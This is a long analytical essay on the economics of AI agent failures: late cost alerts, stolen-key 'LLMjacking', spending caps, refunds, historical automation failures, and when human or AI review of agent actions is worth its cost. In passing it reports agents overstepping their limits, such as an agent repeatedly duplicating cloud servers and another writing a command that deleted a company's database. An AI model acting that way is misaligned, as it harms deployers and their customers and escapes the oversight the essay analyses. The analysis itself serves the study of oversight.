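AWS records an agent's actions much sooner than it reports their cost. According to InfoQ, the activity log CloudTrail shows within minutes that someone has started a server or called a model, but the cost can take up to 24 hours to appear in Cost Explorer. AWS Budgets, which sends spending alerts and can trigger automatic responses, uses the delayed cost data, so an alert can arrive a day late even when it works as designed.

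Suppose a deployer sets an alert at *B* dollars and the agent spends *r* dollars an hour. If the cost data are *d* hours late and someone takes another *h* hours to stop the agent, the final bill is *B* + *r*(*d* + *h*). At DN42's average of $272 an hour, with data a full day late, an alert set at $100 would arrive when the bill had reached about $6,630. Lowering the alert to $10 would save $90, while halving the delay would save more than $3,200.

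The next table applies the same arithmetic to other spending rates. It uses ten minutes for an alert based on the activity log and 24 hours for one based on the slowest cost data.

| Spending pattern | Per hour | In 10 minutes | In 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent taking a six-cent action every five seconds | $43 | $7 | $1,037 |
| DN42, average over the day | $272 | $45 | $6,531 |
| Amazon, average over five months | $500 | $83 | $12,000 |
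| A thousand agents, each taking a six-cent action every five seconds | $43,200 | $7,200 | $1.04 million |
| The accounting agent in the Mandiant report | $50,000 | $8,333 | $1.2 million |

The accounting agent's loop ended within the hour, so its 24-hour figure is what the company would have spent if it had waited for the slowest cost data. A slow response increases the cost in every row. If an alert arrives on Saturday morning and nobody reads it until Monday morning, the deployer pays for another 48 hours of usage.

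Assuming a steady rate is also optimistic, because an agent that keeps duplicating its servers, as the one on DN42 did, spends faster over time. If one set of servers costs $10 an hour and the agent adds another set every hour, it spends $3,000 in its first day, compared with $240 for a single set. At the end of that day, the newest cost data could still show spending of $10 an hour, although the true rate had reached $240 an hour. A deployer who checked the figures would see a small problem and might reasonably put off dealing with it.

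This is why bearing the whole loss didn't protect the DN42 operator. Bearing the loss can lead a deployer to set limits before the agent starts, or to stop it once the spending is visible. In the hours between, the deployer doesn't know about the spending, and bearing more of the loss doesn't change that. A larger share of the loss does give the deployer more reason to set limits beforehand, but people prepare for losses they expect, and someone who has only ever paid small bills may not expect a large one.

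Alerts based on the activity log can partly avoid the delay. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends an alert whenever anyone starts a large server, and account rules that block expensive server types altogether. The alert would have reached the DN42 operator within minutes. It would be less useful to a firm that starts large servers all day, because most alerts would be about ordinary work.

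### Bills from stolen keys

Many of the most alarming AI bills come from theft rather than an agent's mistakes. An attacker steals the key to a cloud account and uses its AI models at the owner's expense, a practice known as "LLMjacking". eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that such attacks have generated more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. These bills shouldn't count as evidence of how often agents go wrong, because the attacker runs up the charges on purpose.

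The victims face the same late data. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that usually paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken its keys from a server and used them to run Claude through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting AI models. The agency had expected to use Haiku, a cheap model, and pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS had enabled all the models by default.

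Thieves can also spend faster than the DN42 agent did. According to *Everyone is navigating AI security in real time* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Register, attackers ran up $10,138 in about half an hour on the account of Rod Danan, who heads an interview-preparation company. His case and several others happened because developers had published their Google Maps keys, as Google instructed, and Google later let the same keys call its Gemini models. Another victim, Isuru Fonseka, woke up to charges of about A$17,000, although he believed he had a $250 spending cap.

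### What the new spending caps stop

Until 2026, customers who wanted a hard cap on their bill generally had to build it themselves. *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) describes the controls that the two providers have since introduced.

Google Cloud released Spend Caps as a public preview in July. A customer sets a monthly cap on one service within one project, which is a separate section of the customer's account. When spending reaches the cap, Google blocks further chargeable use of that service until someone lifts the cap manually, but it deletes nothing. Google says that caps on AI services take effect within minutes, which is much faster than a day, but spending can continue during those minutes. At the accounting agent's rate of $833 a minute, a $1,000 cap that took five minutes to take effect would allow about $5,200 of spending in total.

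AWS announced its spend limits in September. The customer sets a monthly maximum for a whole project, and AWS sends warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of it. At the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. So far only a limited number of customers have the feature. The lowest limit they can set is $20 or AWS's estimate of their likely spending, whichever is higher, so a customer whom AWS expects to spend $2,000 can't set a limit of $500.

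A $20 limit would have suited the DN42 operator, who spent $20 every four and a half minutes on average. AWS's version applies to the whole project, so it would have covered the servers, load balancers and functions together. Google's version would have required a separate cap on each service, including any that the agent might choose unexpectedly.

The caps are less suitable for the financial company. AWS says its limits are designed for experiments and test environments, and are suitable for live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable. A firm that processes payments could lose more from the pause than from the excess spending. As Heaton points out, the customer has to choose between stopping the service and letting the bill grow. The companies with the most to spend are therefore often the least able to use the cap, unless they put their agents in separate projects that can stop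 without taking down the live system.

A monthly cap also doesn't prevent waste below it. An agent can spend the whole month's allowance in an hour, and the service then stays off until someone intervenes. Google's cap doesn't cover fixed commitments, so the customer keeps paying for capacity it has already agreed to buy. More importantly, a spending cap limits only the provider's charges, so almost no cap would have stopped the command that deleted PocketOS's data.

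A simpler option for customers without access to these features is prepaid credit, which many AI providers sell. A customer who turns off automatic top-ups can't spend more than the balance. Some providers also allow a separate monthly limit for each access key, so a customer can give every agent its own small budget.

### When the provider forgives the bill

AWS reduced the DN42 bill to $1,894, so the operator owed 29% of the original charge. The company had forgiven accidental bills before. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode* (Willison, 2024) describes how Maciej Pocwierz created a storage area on AWS and happened to give it the same name as a placeholder in a widely used program. The storage area received 100 million requests to store data in one day. AWS charged $5 per million such requests, even for those it rejected, but refunded Pocwierz as an exception.

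These refunds work as informal insurance. A customer who makes an expensive mistake recovers part of the loss, and the provider covers it from general revenue. Customers pay no separate premium and have no right to a payout. The provider can often afford to be generous because a forgiven bill costs it only what it spent on supplying the service, which is normally less than the price. However, AWS can cancel only its own charges, not the losses a customer's customer suffers from a disrupted transaction.

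Insurance can weaken caution, an effect economists call moral hazard. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1% chance of a $6,531 bill, and setting proper limits would take half an hour of work worth $30. The expected loss is about $65, so the limits are worth setting. If the operator expects AWS to forgive 71% of any such bill, AWS bears about $46 of that expected loss and the operator only $19, so setting the limits is no longer worth $30 to the operator.

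The effect is probably weaker than this in practice, because few customers can count on a refund and asking for one takes time. Two refunds are too few to show how often AWS agrees to such requests. After stopping the agent, the DN42 operator proposed to start a smaller one with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second, which suggests that the bill had made the operator somewhat more cautious. But InfoQ also quotes the operator as saying that "next time a better agent is needed", and a better agent with the same unrestricted key could produce another large bill.

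Refunds also give the provider a reason to prevent the losses, because it then bears part of them. If customers always paid in full, AWS would earn money from runaway usage and have less reason to speed up its cost data or change its default settings. After Pocwierz's case, Willison called on AWS to reconsider charging for rejected requests, and Jeff Barr of AWS replied that the company agreed.

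## What earlier automation failures show

Software that cost very little to run could cause large losses long before language models were connected to databases. Examples include a stockbroker's faulty order router in 2012, a wrong input at Amazon in 2017 and a defective security update in 2024. None of these failures involved an AI agent, so they help show which problems are new to agents and which automation already had. The official findings and the companies' own post-mortems are also more detailed than most public accounts of agent failures.

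### Knight Capital: 212 orders and 4 million trades

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's automated router, SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges until it had traded the full amount. The router still contained Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to determine when to stop sending orders. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg with nothing to stop it, and didn't retest the code.

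Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on each order. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

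On 1 August the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million a minute and $115 a trade.

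From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a very large position building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. The engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because orders reaching those servers now started Power Peg too.

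As with the runaway cloud bills, the firm that made the mistake bore the loss, and the prospect of that loss didn't prevent the mistake. Knight's loss was probably larger than the combined net loss to everyone, since much of the $460 million went to the traders on the other side. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some outside investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and others got better ones.

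### The checks the law already required

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The rule covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to do two things before an order reaches the market:

- stop orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a pre-set limit on credit or capital
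- stop erroneous orders, including duplicates and orders outside set ranges of price or size

Brokers must also keep a written description of their controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight had controls at earlier points in its system but not enough on the orders leaving SMARS, its router. For example, it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool recorded trades after they happened and relied on people to watch it. The tool didn't display the limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

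An enforced limit would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they increased by about $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit in less than a second. Even a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, and if losses grew in proportion, the firm would have lost about $7 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

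Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied with the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk accidentally used data from a disaster drill to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't look broadly for similar ones. In March 2012, the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than certifying that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error.

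Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it could have added little to the firm's reasons for being careful. Enforcement before August 2012 would have made the rule far more useful.

The missing safeguard was also cheap. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. If the check had taken a second technician an hour, at the $60 wage used earlier, it would have been worth doing even if it reduced the chance of this loss by only 1 in 7 million.

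### One wrong input at Amazon

Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes a disruption on 28 February 2017 in Northern Virginia to S3, the storage service that many websites and apps use to hold their files. An engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command from an established set of instructions, meaning to remove a few servers. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more.

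Some of those servers supported the index that records where every stored file is, and others supported the system that finds space for new files. Both systems needed a full restart. AWS had not done one in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously in that time. Restarting took longer than the company expected, and S3 returned to normal four hours and 17 minutes after the command. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update its public status page properly because the page's controls depended on S3.

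*Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) lists Slack and Trello among the services that had problems. AWS apologised to its customers but did not say how much the outage had cost them or the company.

AWS changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses to take any system below the minimum it needs to run. The old instructions had relied on the engineer to enter the right number. The new limit works whether the wrong number comes from an engineer, a script or an AI agent, because it depends only on what the command would do.

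### CrowdStrike: one file and 8.5 million machines

Part of CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, and loads early each time a computer starts. This lets Falcon watch for malware that starts before ordinary programs do, but an error in that part can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a new way to detect certain attacks. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information to examine, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the tests and the first updates all used a wildcard, which matches any value, for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July an update specified a particular value, and customers' computers crashed when they tried to read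 the missing item. CrowdStrike's validation program had approved the update because it was also written for 21 items.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Linux and Apple computers were unaffected because they don't use the file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. Many of the affected devices crashed again each time they restarted, and about 99% of the Windows installations were back online only after ten days.

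CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and to let customers choose when they receive them. If the company had sent the file to one computer in a hundred and then waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. But staging helps only if the fault appears during the wait. Knight also installed its code in stages over several days, but the fault didn't appear then because the orders that triggered it didn't arrive until 1 August.

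### Who paid for the CrowdStrike outage

The most specific loss figures come from airlines that are trying to recover the money. Delta put its loss at more than $500 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. It cancelled 7,000 flights. United cancelled more than 1,600 and claims losses of more than $113.6 million, the aviation news site ch-aviation reports. Both claims work out at about $71,000 per cancelled flight. That similarity makes the figures slightly more credible, although each airline had a reason to estimate high. United's total includes revenue it says it lost on flights that ran as scheduled.

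United's insurance left the first $50 million of any loss with the airline and covered up to $200 million above that. By United's own figures, insurance could pay at most $63.6 million, or 56% of the loss. United says seven of its eight insurers accepted the claim and only Homesite, which had provided $5 million of the cover, refused to pay. The two companies took the dispute to court in July 2026. Homesite argues that United chose to compensate its passengers when no law required it to, and that United is counting money recovered from third parties towards the $50 million it had to bear itself. Homesite also says third parties have already fully compensated United, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. So even with a detailed claim and a large insurance programme, it is unclear how much of the loss United finally bore.

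CrowdStrike reports its own costs from the incident in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026. Net of insurance, it recorded expenses of $60.1 million in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the year after, excluding the packages of concessions it offered customers. The total of $177.8 million is 29% of what the two airlines claim to have lost. It includes CrowdStrike's legal and professional fees, so it isn't compensation to the airlines. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial in amount and says insurance covers them entirely.

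CrowdStrike's contract with Delta may keep its liability low. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said he was confident that any surviving claims would be "contractually capped in the single-digit-millions of dollars". If the cap were $9 million and Delta's estimate were right, CrowdStrike would cover less than 2% of Delta's loss. Courts are often unwilling to apply such caps to gross negligence, a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary mistake, so CrowdStrike may owe far more if Delta can prove it.

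In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed some of Delta's claims against CrowdStrike but let Delta try to prove gross negligence. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of its lawsuit, while the trade press described most of it as dismantled. Reuters' account seems more useful because the gross negligence claim survived. By March 2026 the two sides were still gathering evidence, and no court had decided who should pay.

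Delta will also have to show how much of its loss CrowdStrike caused. United received the same file but cancelled fewer than a quarter as many flights, so the airlines' own systems and recovery plans probably account for some of the difference.

Passengers had no say in either company's choice of software. Some sued CrowdStrike, but a federal court dismissed the case in June 2025. The court reasoned, as quoted by CrowdStrike, that federal airline law displaces state-law claims about airline services even when the defendant isn't an airline. The passengers have appealed. United says it spent $20.4 million on meals, hotels and travel credits, or about $100 for each of the 200,000 people it stranded.

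### What is different about agents

| | Knight Capital | Amazon S3 | CrowdStrike | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per action | One automated order | A moment of an engineer's time | One file sent to each computer | About six cents |
| Speed | About 1,500 trades a second | One command | One update | One action every few seconds per agent |
| Who bore the loss | Knight | AWS and its customers, in unknown shares | Largely customers so far, with lawsuits pending | The deployer and often its customers |
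| Could engineers reproduce it? | Yes | Yes, with the same input | Yes | Not reliably |

Actions were cheap before agents. If an engineer earns $60 an hour, a command that takes a minute to type costs a dollar in labor, whatever the command does. Agents also aren't especially fast. A thousand of them, each acting every five seconds, would take 200 actions a second, about a seventh of the rate at which Knight traded.

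With AI agents, decisions themselves have become cheap. Knight paid engineers to write the router's rules, and the router then applied those rules to every order. An agent makes a new choice at every step for about six cents, and it may choose something that nobody wrote down or considered. PocketOS's developers could not have found the command that deleted their database by reading a program, because the command did not exist until the agent wrote it.

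Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that AI providers often disclaim consequential damages (knock-on losses such as lost business), leaving users to bear them. A deployer whose agent goes wrong may therefore be in much the same position with its model provider as Delta is with CrowdStrike. The model provider has a better excuse, though, because it usually doesn't choose the agent's permissions, whereas CrowdStrike wrote the file that crashed the computers.

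Fixed programs and agents differ most in testing. Tests of fixed programs can also miss faults, as CrowdStrike's did for five months. But once its engineers knew what triggered the crash, they could reproduce it, correct the count and test every field with a specific value. The company could then say the same scenario was "now incapable of recurring". An agent can respond differently to the same request, as the uneven token use in Bai and colleagues' repeated runs suggests. Its surroundings also change between testing and live use, which Xu and colleagues count as part of the risk.

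So a tester can at best estimate how often an agent goes wrong. If the chance of a harmful error is *p* per action, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent test actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so an agent that makes no harmful errors in 1,000 test actions could still plausibly make one in every 333 actions. Showing that an agent errs less than once in 4 million actions, the break-even rate for the deleted television season, would take 12 million test actions without a harmful error. At six cents each, those would cost $720,000, and the result would hold only for work that resembled the tests.

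Many of the older remedies still apply, because they limit what an action can do, whatever the reason for it. A capital limit would stop an agent's long run of mistaken orders just as it would have stopped Knight's router. Staged release helps with new versions of a model, which could otherwise reach thousands of deployers at once, much as CrowdStrike's file did. It doesn't prevent a single bad decision by a version that has worked well for months.

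### The errors that automation prevented

Like the public agent failures, these cases were selected because they were disasters, so they can't show whether automation does more harm than the manual work it replaced. The SEC says in its order that automated trading gave investors faster execution and lowered some of their costs, but it doesn't measure either benefit or count the mistakes automation avoided.

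The cases offer some indirect evidence. Two of the three began with a manual error, when Knight's technician missed a server and Amazon's engineer entered the wrong input. Software could have done or checked either step, and Amazon's remedy was an automatic check. A program that copies code to all eight servers won't skip one, but it will also install any error in the code on all eight.

Automation can therefore reduce the average loss while making the worst one larger. Suppose a firm's staff make 1,000 mistakes a year that cost $100 each, for a total of $100,000. A program that replaces them makes no small mistakes but has a 1 in 20 chance each year of a failure that costs $1 million. Its expected loss is $50,000 a year, so the firm is right to switch if it can survive a $1 million loss. Knight had what the SEC called "significant net capital problems" after its 45-minute failure, and within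 a year its parent company had combined with another trading firm.

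## How cheap actions change the decision to deploy and to check

The firm in that example only had to compare two annual totals and choose the smaller. A deployer must make a similar comparison for each kind of action an agent might take, and must also decide whether to pay someone to check the action before it takes effect.

Suppose a task is worth *v* to the deployer. As before, the action costs *c* to run and has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and the deployer bears a share *s* of that loss. Two letters take on new meanings here: *r* is the cost of reviewing one action, and *q* is the fraction of losses that a review prevents. The deployer's expected gain is

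- *v* − *c* − *spL* without a review
- *v* − *c* − *r* − *s*(1 − *q*)*pL* with a review.

A review costs the deployer *r* and saves it *sqpL*, so it pays only when *sqpL* > *r*. For society as a whole, *s* is 1 and the test becomes *qpL* > *r*. Because neither test includes *v* or *c*, these help determine how many tasks the deployer gives to agents (what economists call the activity level) but not how carefully the agents' work is done (the care level).

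### A review that costs $2 and prevents $2.70 of losses

Suppose an agent updates database records for five cents an action. One action in 100,000 corrupts the database and causes a $300,000 loss, so the expected loss is $3 per action. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour can check an action in two minutes, for $2, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. The review prevents $2.70 of expected loss, so it is worth doing. But a deployer that pays for the review gains from it only if the deployer bears more than about 74% of the loss ($2 ÷ $2.70).

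| Expected cost per action | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $3.05 | $2.35 |
| Deployer who bears 80% of the loss | $2.45 | $2.29 |
| Deployer who bears 50% of the loss | $1.55 | $2.20 |

The deployer who bears half the loss saves 65 cents per action by skipping the review, while everyone together loses 70 cents. The deployer may therefore skip the review even if they know the risk exactly.

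The rule treats each action as separate, so it gives an all-or-nothing answer for actions of the same kind. But agents' errors can compound, as when the agent on DN42 kept duplicating its own servers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a simpler model, in which the deployer bears every loss and a review catches every error. Let *h* be the expected harm from an unreviewed action, *a* the share of actions that nobody reviews, and *β* a measure of how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is then *r*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

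If errors don't spread (*β* = 0), the deployer should review every action when the expected harm *h* is greater than the review cost *r*, and none otherwise. If errors spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when *h* is less than *r*, because each additional unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous. In the paper's examples, the deployer should review about a fifth of actions when *h* is a third of *r*, and more than nine-tenths when *h* is 80% of *r*.

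### What a lower compute cost changes

Now suppose the compute cost falls from $0.50 to $0.05 and the deployer bears half the loss. The deployer's expected cost for an unreviewed action falls from $2.00 to $1.55, so tasks worth between those amounts become worthwhile for the deployer. But the expected cost to everyone, including the deployer, is $3.05 per task, or $2.35 with a review, so these tasks are not worth doing either way. A task worth $1.75, for example, gives the deployer an expected gain of $0.20 and everyone else an expected loss of $1.50.

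The lower price also saves 45 cents on every task the deployer was already doing. If the values of the new tasks are evenly spread, each new task causes an average net loss of about $1.28 across everyone affected. So the savings on 1,000 old tasks cover the net losses on about 350 new ones. If the price cut leads to more new tasks than that, cheaper computing makes people worse off overall.

By contrast, a deployer who bears the whole loss and knows the risk reviews every action at either price, and the lowest task value it accepts falls from $2.80 to $2.35. Each new task is worth at least its total cost to everyone, so the price cut causes no distortion. A lower price does harm only if the deployer already counts less than the full loss, because it then undercounts the loss on more actions.

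Underestimating how often an agent errs can affect a deployer's decisions in the same way as not bearing the full loss from its errors. A deployer who bears the whole loss but thinks the agent errs half as often as it does will behave the same as one who knows the true rate and bears half the loss.

### Where the gap comes from

Some of the loss falls on outsiders, such as the car rental firms in the PocketOS case. Courts and contracts can move such losses back to the deployer, but that may not be enough. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that making AI operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor their systems.

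A legal duty to pay also has little effect on a deployer that can't pay. A firm with $90,000 in assets can lose at most $90,000, so its share of a $300,000 loss to others is at most 0.3, whatever a court awards. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In the database example, a firm would need about $222,000 in assets before the threat of damages made the review worthwhile. Cheap agents probably make this problem more common, because almost any firm can afford the $50 a month it costs to run 1,000 actions.

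Even when a rich firm bears the whole loss, its employees may bear none of it, as with Amazon's overspending on Claude. Reviewing 1,000 actions a month at two minutes each takes about 33 hours. Employees whose managers count finished tasks can save most of that time by approving actions without reading them, and they may have moved to other jobs by the time a disaster happens.

The last source is inexperience with rare losses, which can mislead even a firm with plenty of money and well-designed incentives. A deployer that takes 1,000 actions a month takes 36,000 in three years. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, the chance of seeing no loss in that time is (1 − 0.00001)^36,000, or about 70%.

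Suppose many such firms skip the review. After three years, about 70% of them have each saved $72,000 in review costs and lost nothing. The other 30% have each suffered at least one $300,000 loss. Reviews would have prevented an average of $97,200 in losses per firm, more than they cost, but most of the firms have seen only evidence that reviews are a waste of money.

For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a month, three years without a loss is weak evidence of safety. If a deployer initially thinks it equally likely that the agent causes a loss once in 100,000 actions or once in a million, this record should lower the probability of the worse rate only from 50% to about 42%. Even at the worse rate, it would take 25 years to have a 95% chance of seeing a loss.

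Tests can provide experience faster, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reliable testing of agents that take many steps is too expensive for most deployers. In the database example, running the 300,000 test actions that match those 25 years would cost $15,000. The deployer would also have to build a realistic copy of its systems and have someone recognise the harmful results.

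Average scores can mislead too. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, one model averaged 0.927 across all the workflows tested but scored 0.319 on reconciling statements. A deployer who relied on the average would badly underestimate how often that model gets reconciliations wrong.

### Why unverified deployment can pay

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy, comparing the cost to automate each task with the cost to verify it. The cost to automate falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost to verify is an expert's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for the true outcome to emerge and divided by the expert's experience.

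The time it takes to learn whether a result is right matters because someone has to answer for it until then. A mistake in a computer program may show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people can judge the likely outcome sooner, but they earn higher wages. If their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive as they get better.

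In this model, firms automate a task when an agent can do it for less than a human wage. This is safe only if verification also costs less than someone is willing to pay for it. Catalini and colleagues call tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". They expect this zone to grow because cheaper computing lets agents do more tasks without making those tasks easier to verify.

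They argue that firms will deploy agents on these tasks anyway, because a firm compares the cost of verification with only its own share of the possible loss. Their model includes the fraction of the social loss that a deployer takes into account, which plays the same role as *s*. As that fraction approaches zero, so does the effort that firms put into verification. Checks also produce tools and knowledge about how agents fail that other firms can use, so each firm has some reason to leave the checking to others.

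Competition can add to the pressure. If buyers can't tell checked work from unchecked work, they have little reason to pay more for it, and careful suppliers lose business. In the database example, a review costs $2. When an action costs $0.50 to run, adding a review makes the immediate bill five times as large. When the action costs $0.05, adding a review makes the bill 41 times as large. The review is then nearly the whole bill, so a manager looking for savings is more likely to notice it.

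Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of capable reviewers to shrink. People learn to check work by first doing it, and agents are taking over the entry-level work. Experts' corrections also become training data that helps automate their own jobs. The paper cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This supports the claim that junior jobs are disappearing, but doesn't show that firms will run short of reviewers years later.

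The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how large the Runaway Risk Zone is. Its explanation of why firms skip verification is convincing where deployers bear little of the loss. The falling cost of automation can't by itself lead firms to skip reviews that are worth their cost, because a deployer who has accurate beliefs and bears the whole loss will pay for them.

### Does checking have to take human time?

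The prediction of a growing gap also depends on verification remaining slow and human. It remains so partly because of how Catalini and colleagues define it. Once a machine can measure whether work is correct, for example by running a test on code, they count that check as execution, and only the rest as human verification. But if software can take over part of a review, *r* falls for the deployer, whatever the check is called.

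Software already does some demanding checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, which proposes possible errors in a solution and then separately tests whether each one is real. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rarely rejecting a correct one, so that experts have less to read. OSVerify found errors in published research papers and helped resolve three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a field of pure mathematics. The papers' authors confirmed the errors and experts confirmed the results on the conjectures, so people were still needed, but they had less searching to do.

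AI can also help build the checks. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an AI agent that started from a blank prompt designed a checker about 70% as good as a human expert's in 5% of the time. The researchers also re-examined 30 agent runs that human annotators had marked successful and judged that 8 had failed, so human review is an imperfect standard for judging automated checkers.

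*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models review AI-generated work, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the model that had generated the material, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised this to 56.7%. That combination didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small and had a single author.

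A weak check can still be worthwhile if it is cheap. If two AI reviews cost 20 cents together and catch 56.7% of harmful database actions, they prevent $1.70 of expected loss per action. The deployer then gains from using them if it bears more than about 12% of the loss, compared with 74% for the human review. The total expected cost to everyone is $1.55 per action, compared with $2.35 with a human reviewer, even though the AI reviews miss far more harmful actions.

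Human review becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows. If that loss is $3 million instead of $300,000, the expected total cost is $13.24 with the AI reviews alone and $5.05 with the human review alone. Using both lowers it to $3.55, provided the human catches 90% of what the AI missed.

All these figures assume that AI reviewers would catch harmful actions as often as they caught the planted errors, which may be too optimistic. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Planted errors may fall outside those blind spots. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Song, analyzed more than 350 language models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the costliest mistakes are ones that both models make, AI reviews could catch most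 errors but prevent much less than half of the losses.

Human reviewers, by contrast, get bored when they rarely find anything. In the database example, a full-time reviewer would see a harmful action about once every 20 months, on average. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets. If boredom lowered the reviewer's catch rate from 90% to 60%, the review would prevent only $1.80 of expected loss and would no longer be worth its $2 cost, even counting everyone's losses.

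Paying reviewers to stay alert gets harder as agents improve. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which finds that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose careful attention takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort per action, and the only reward is a bonus for each harmful action caught. If the reviewer catches about one in every 111,000 actions, the bonus must be about $111,000. The average payment is still only $1 per action, but few firms would promise such a bonus and few reviewers would want to depend on it.

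More actions also require more reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a firm's review capacity doesn't grow just because its agents can produce more work. Greater volume can also outweigh greater accuracy. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, an agency's applications triple and its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. The paper also argues that delegating the checks to AI doesn't remove the limit on human review, because a person remains accountable for the result and must verify the AI's checks.

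That person doesn't have to review every action, though. Suppose a filter could pick out a tenth of the database actions that included 80% of the harmful ones. Reviewing only those would cost an average of 20 cents per action and prevent $2.16 of expected loss, so a deployer would gain if it bore more than about 9% of the loss. The filter needs information about which actions are more likely to be harmful. In *The Checking Problem*, reviewers start with the outputs for which the AI tool reports the least confidence, so they have nothing to sort by if the tool doesn't report its confidence.

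Human time therefore limits routine actions with moderate losses less than Catalini and colleagues assume, but it limits actions that could cause very large losses more than they assume, especially when no filter can identify the dangerous ones.

### Small improvements and sudden changes

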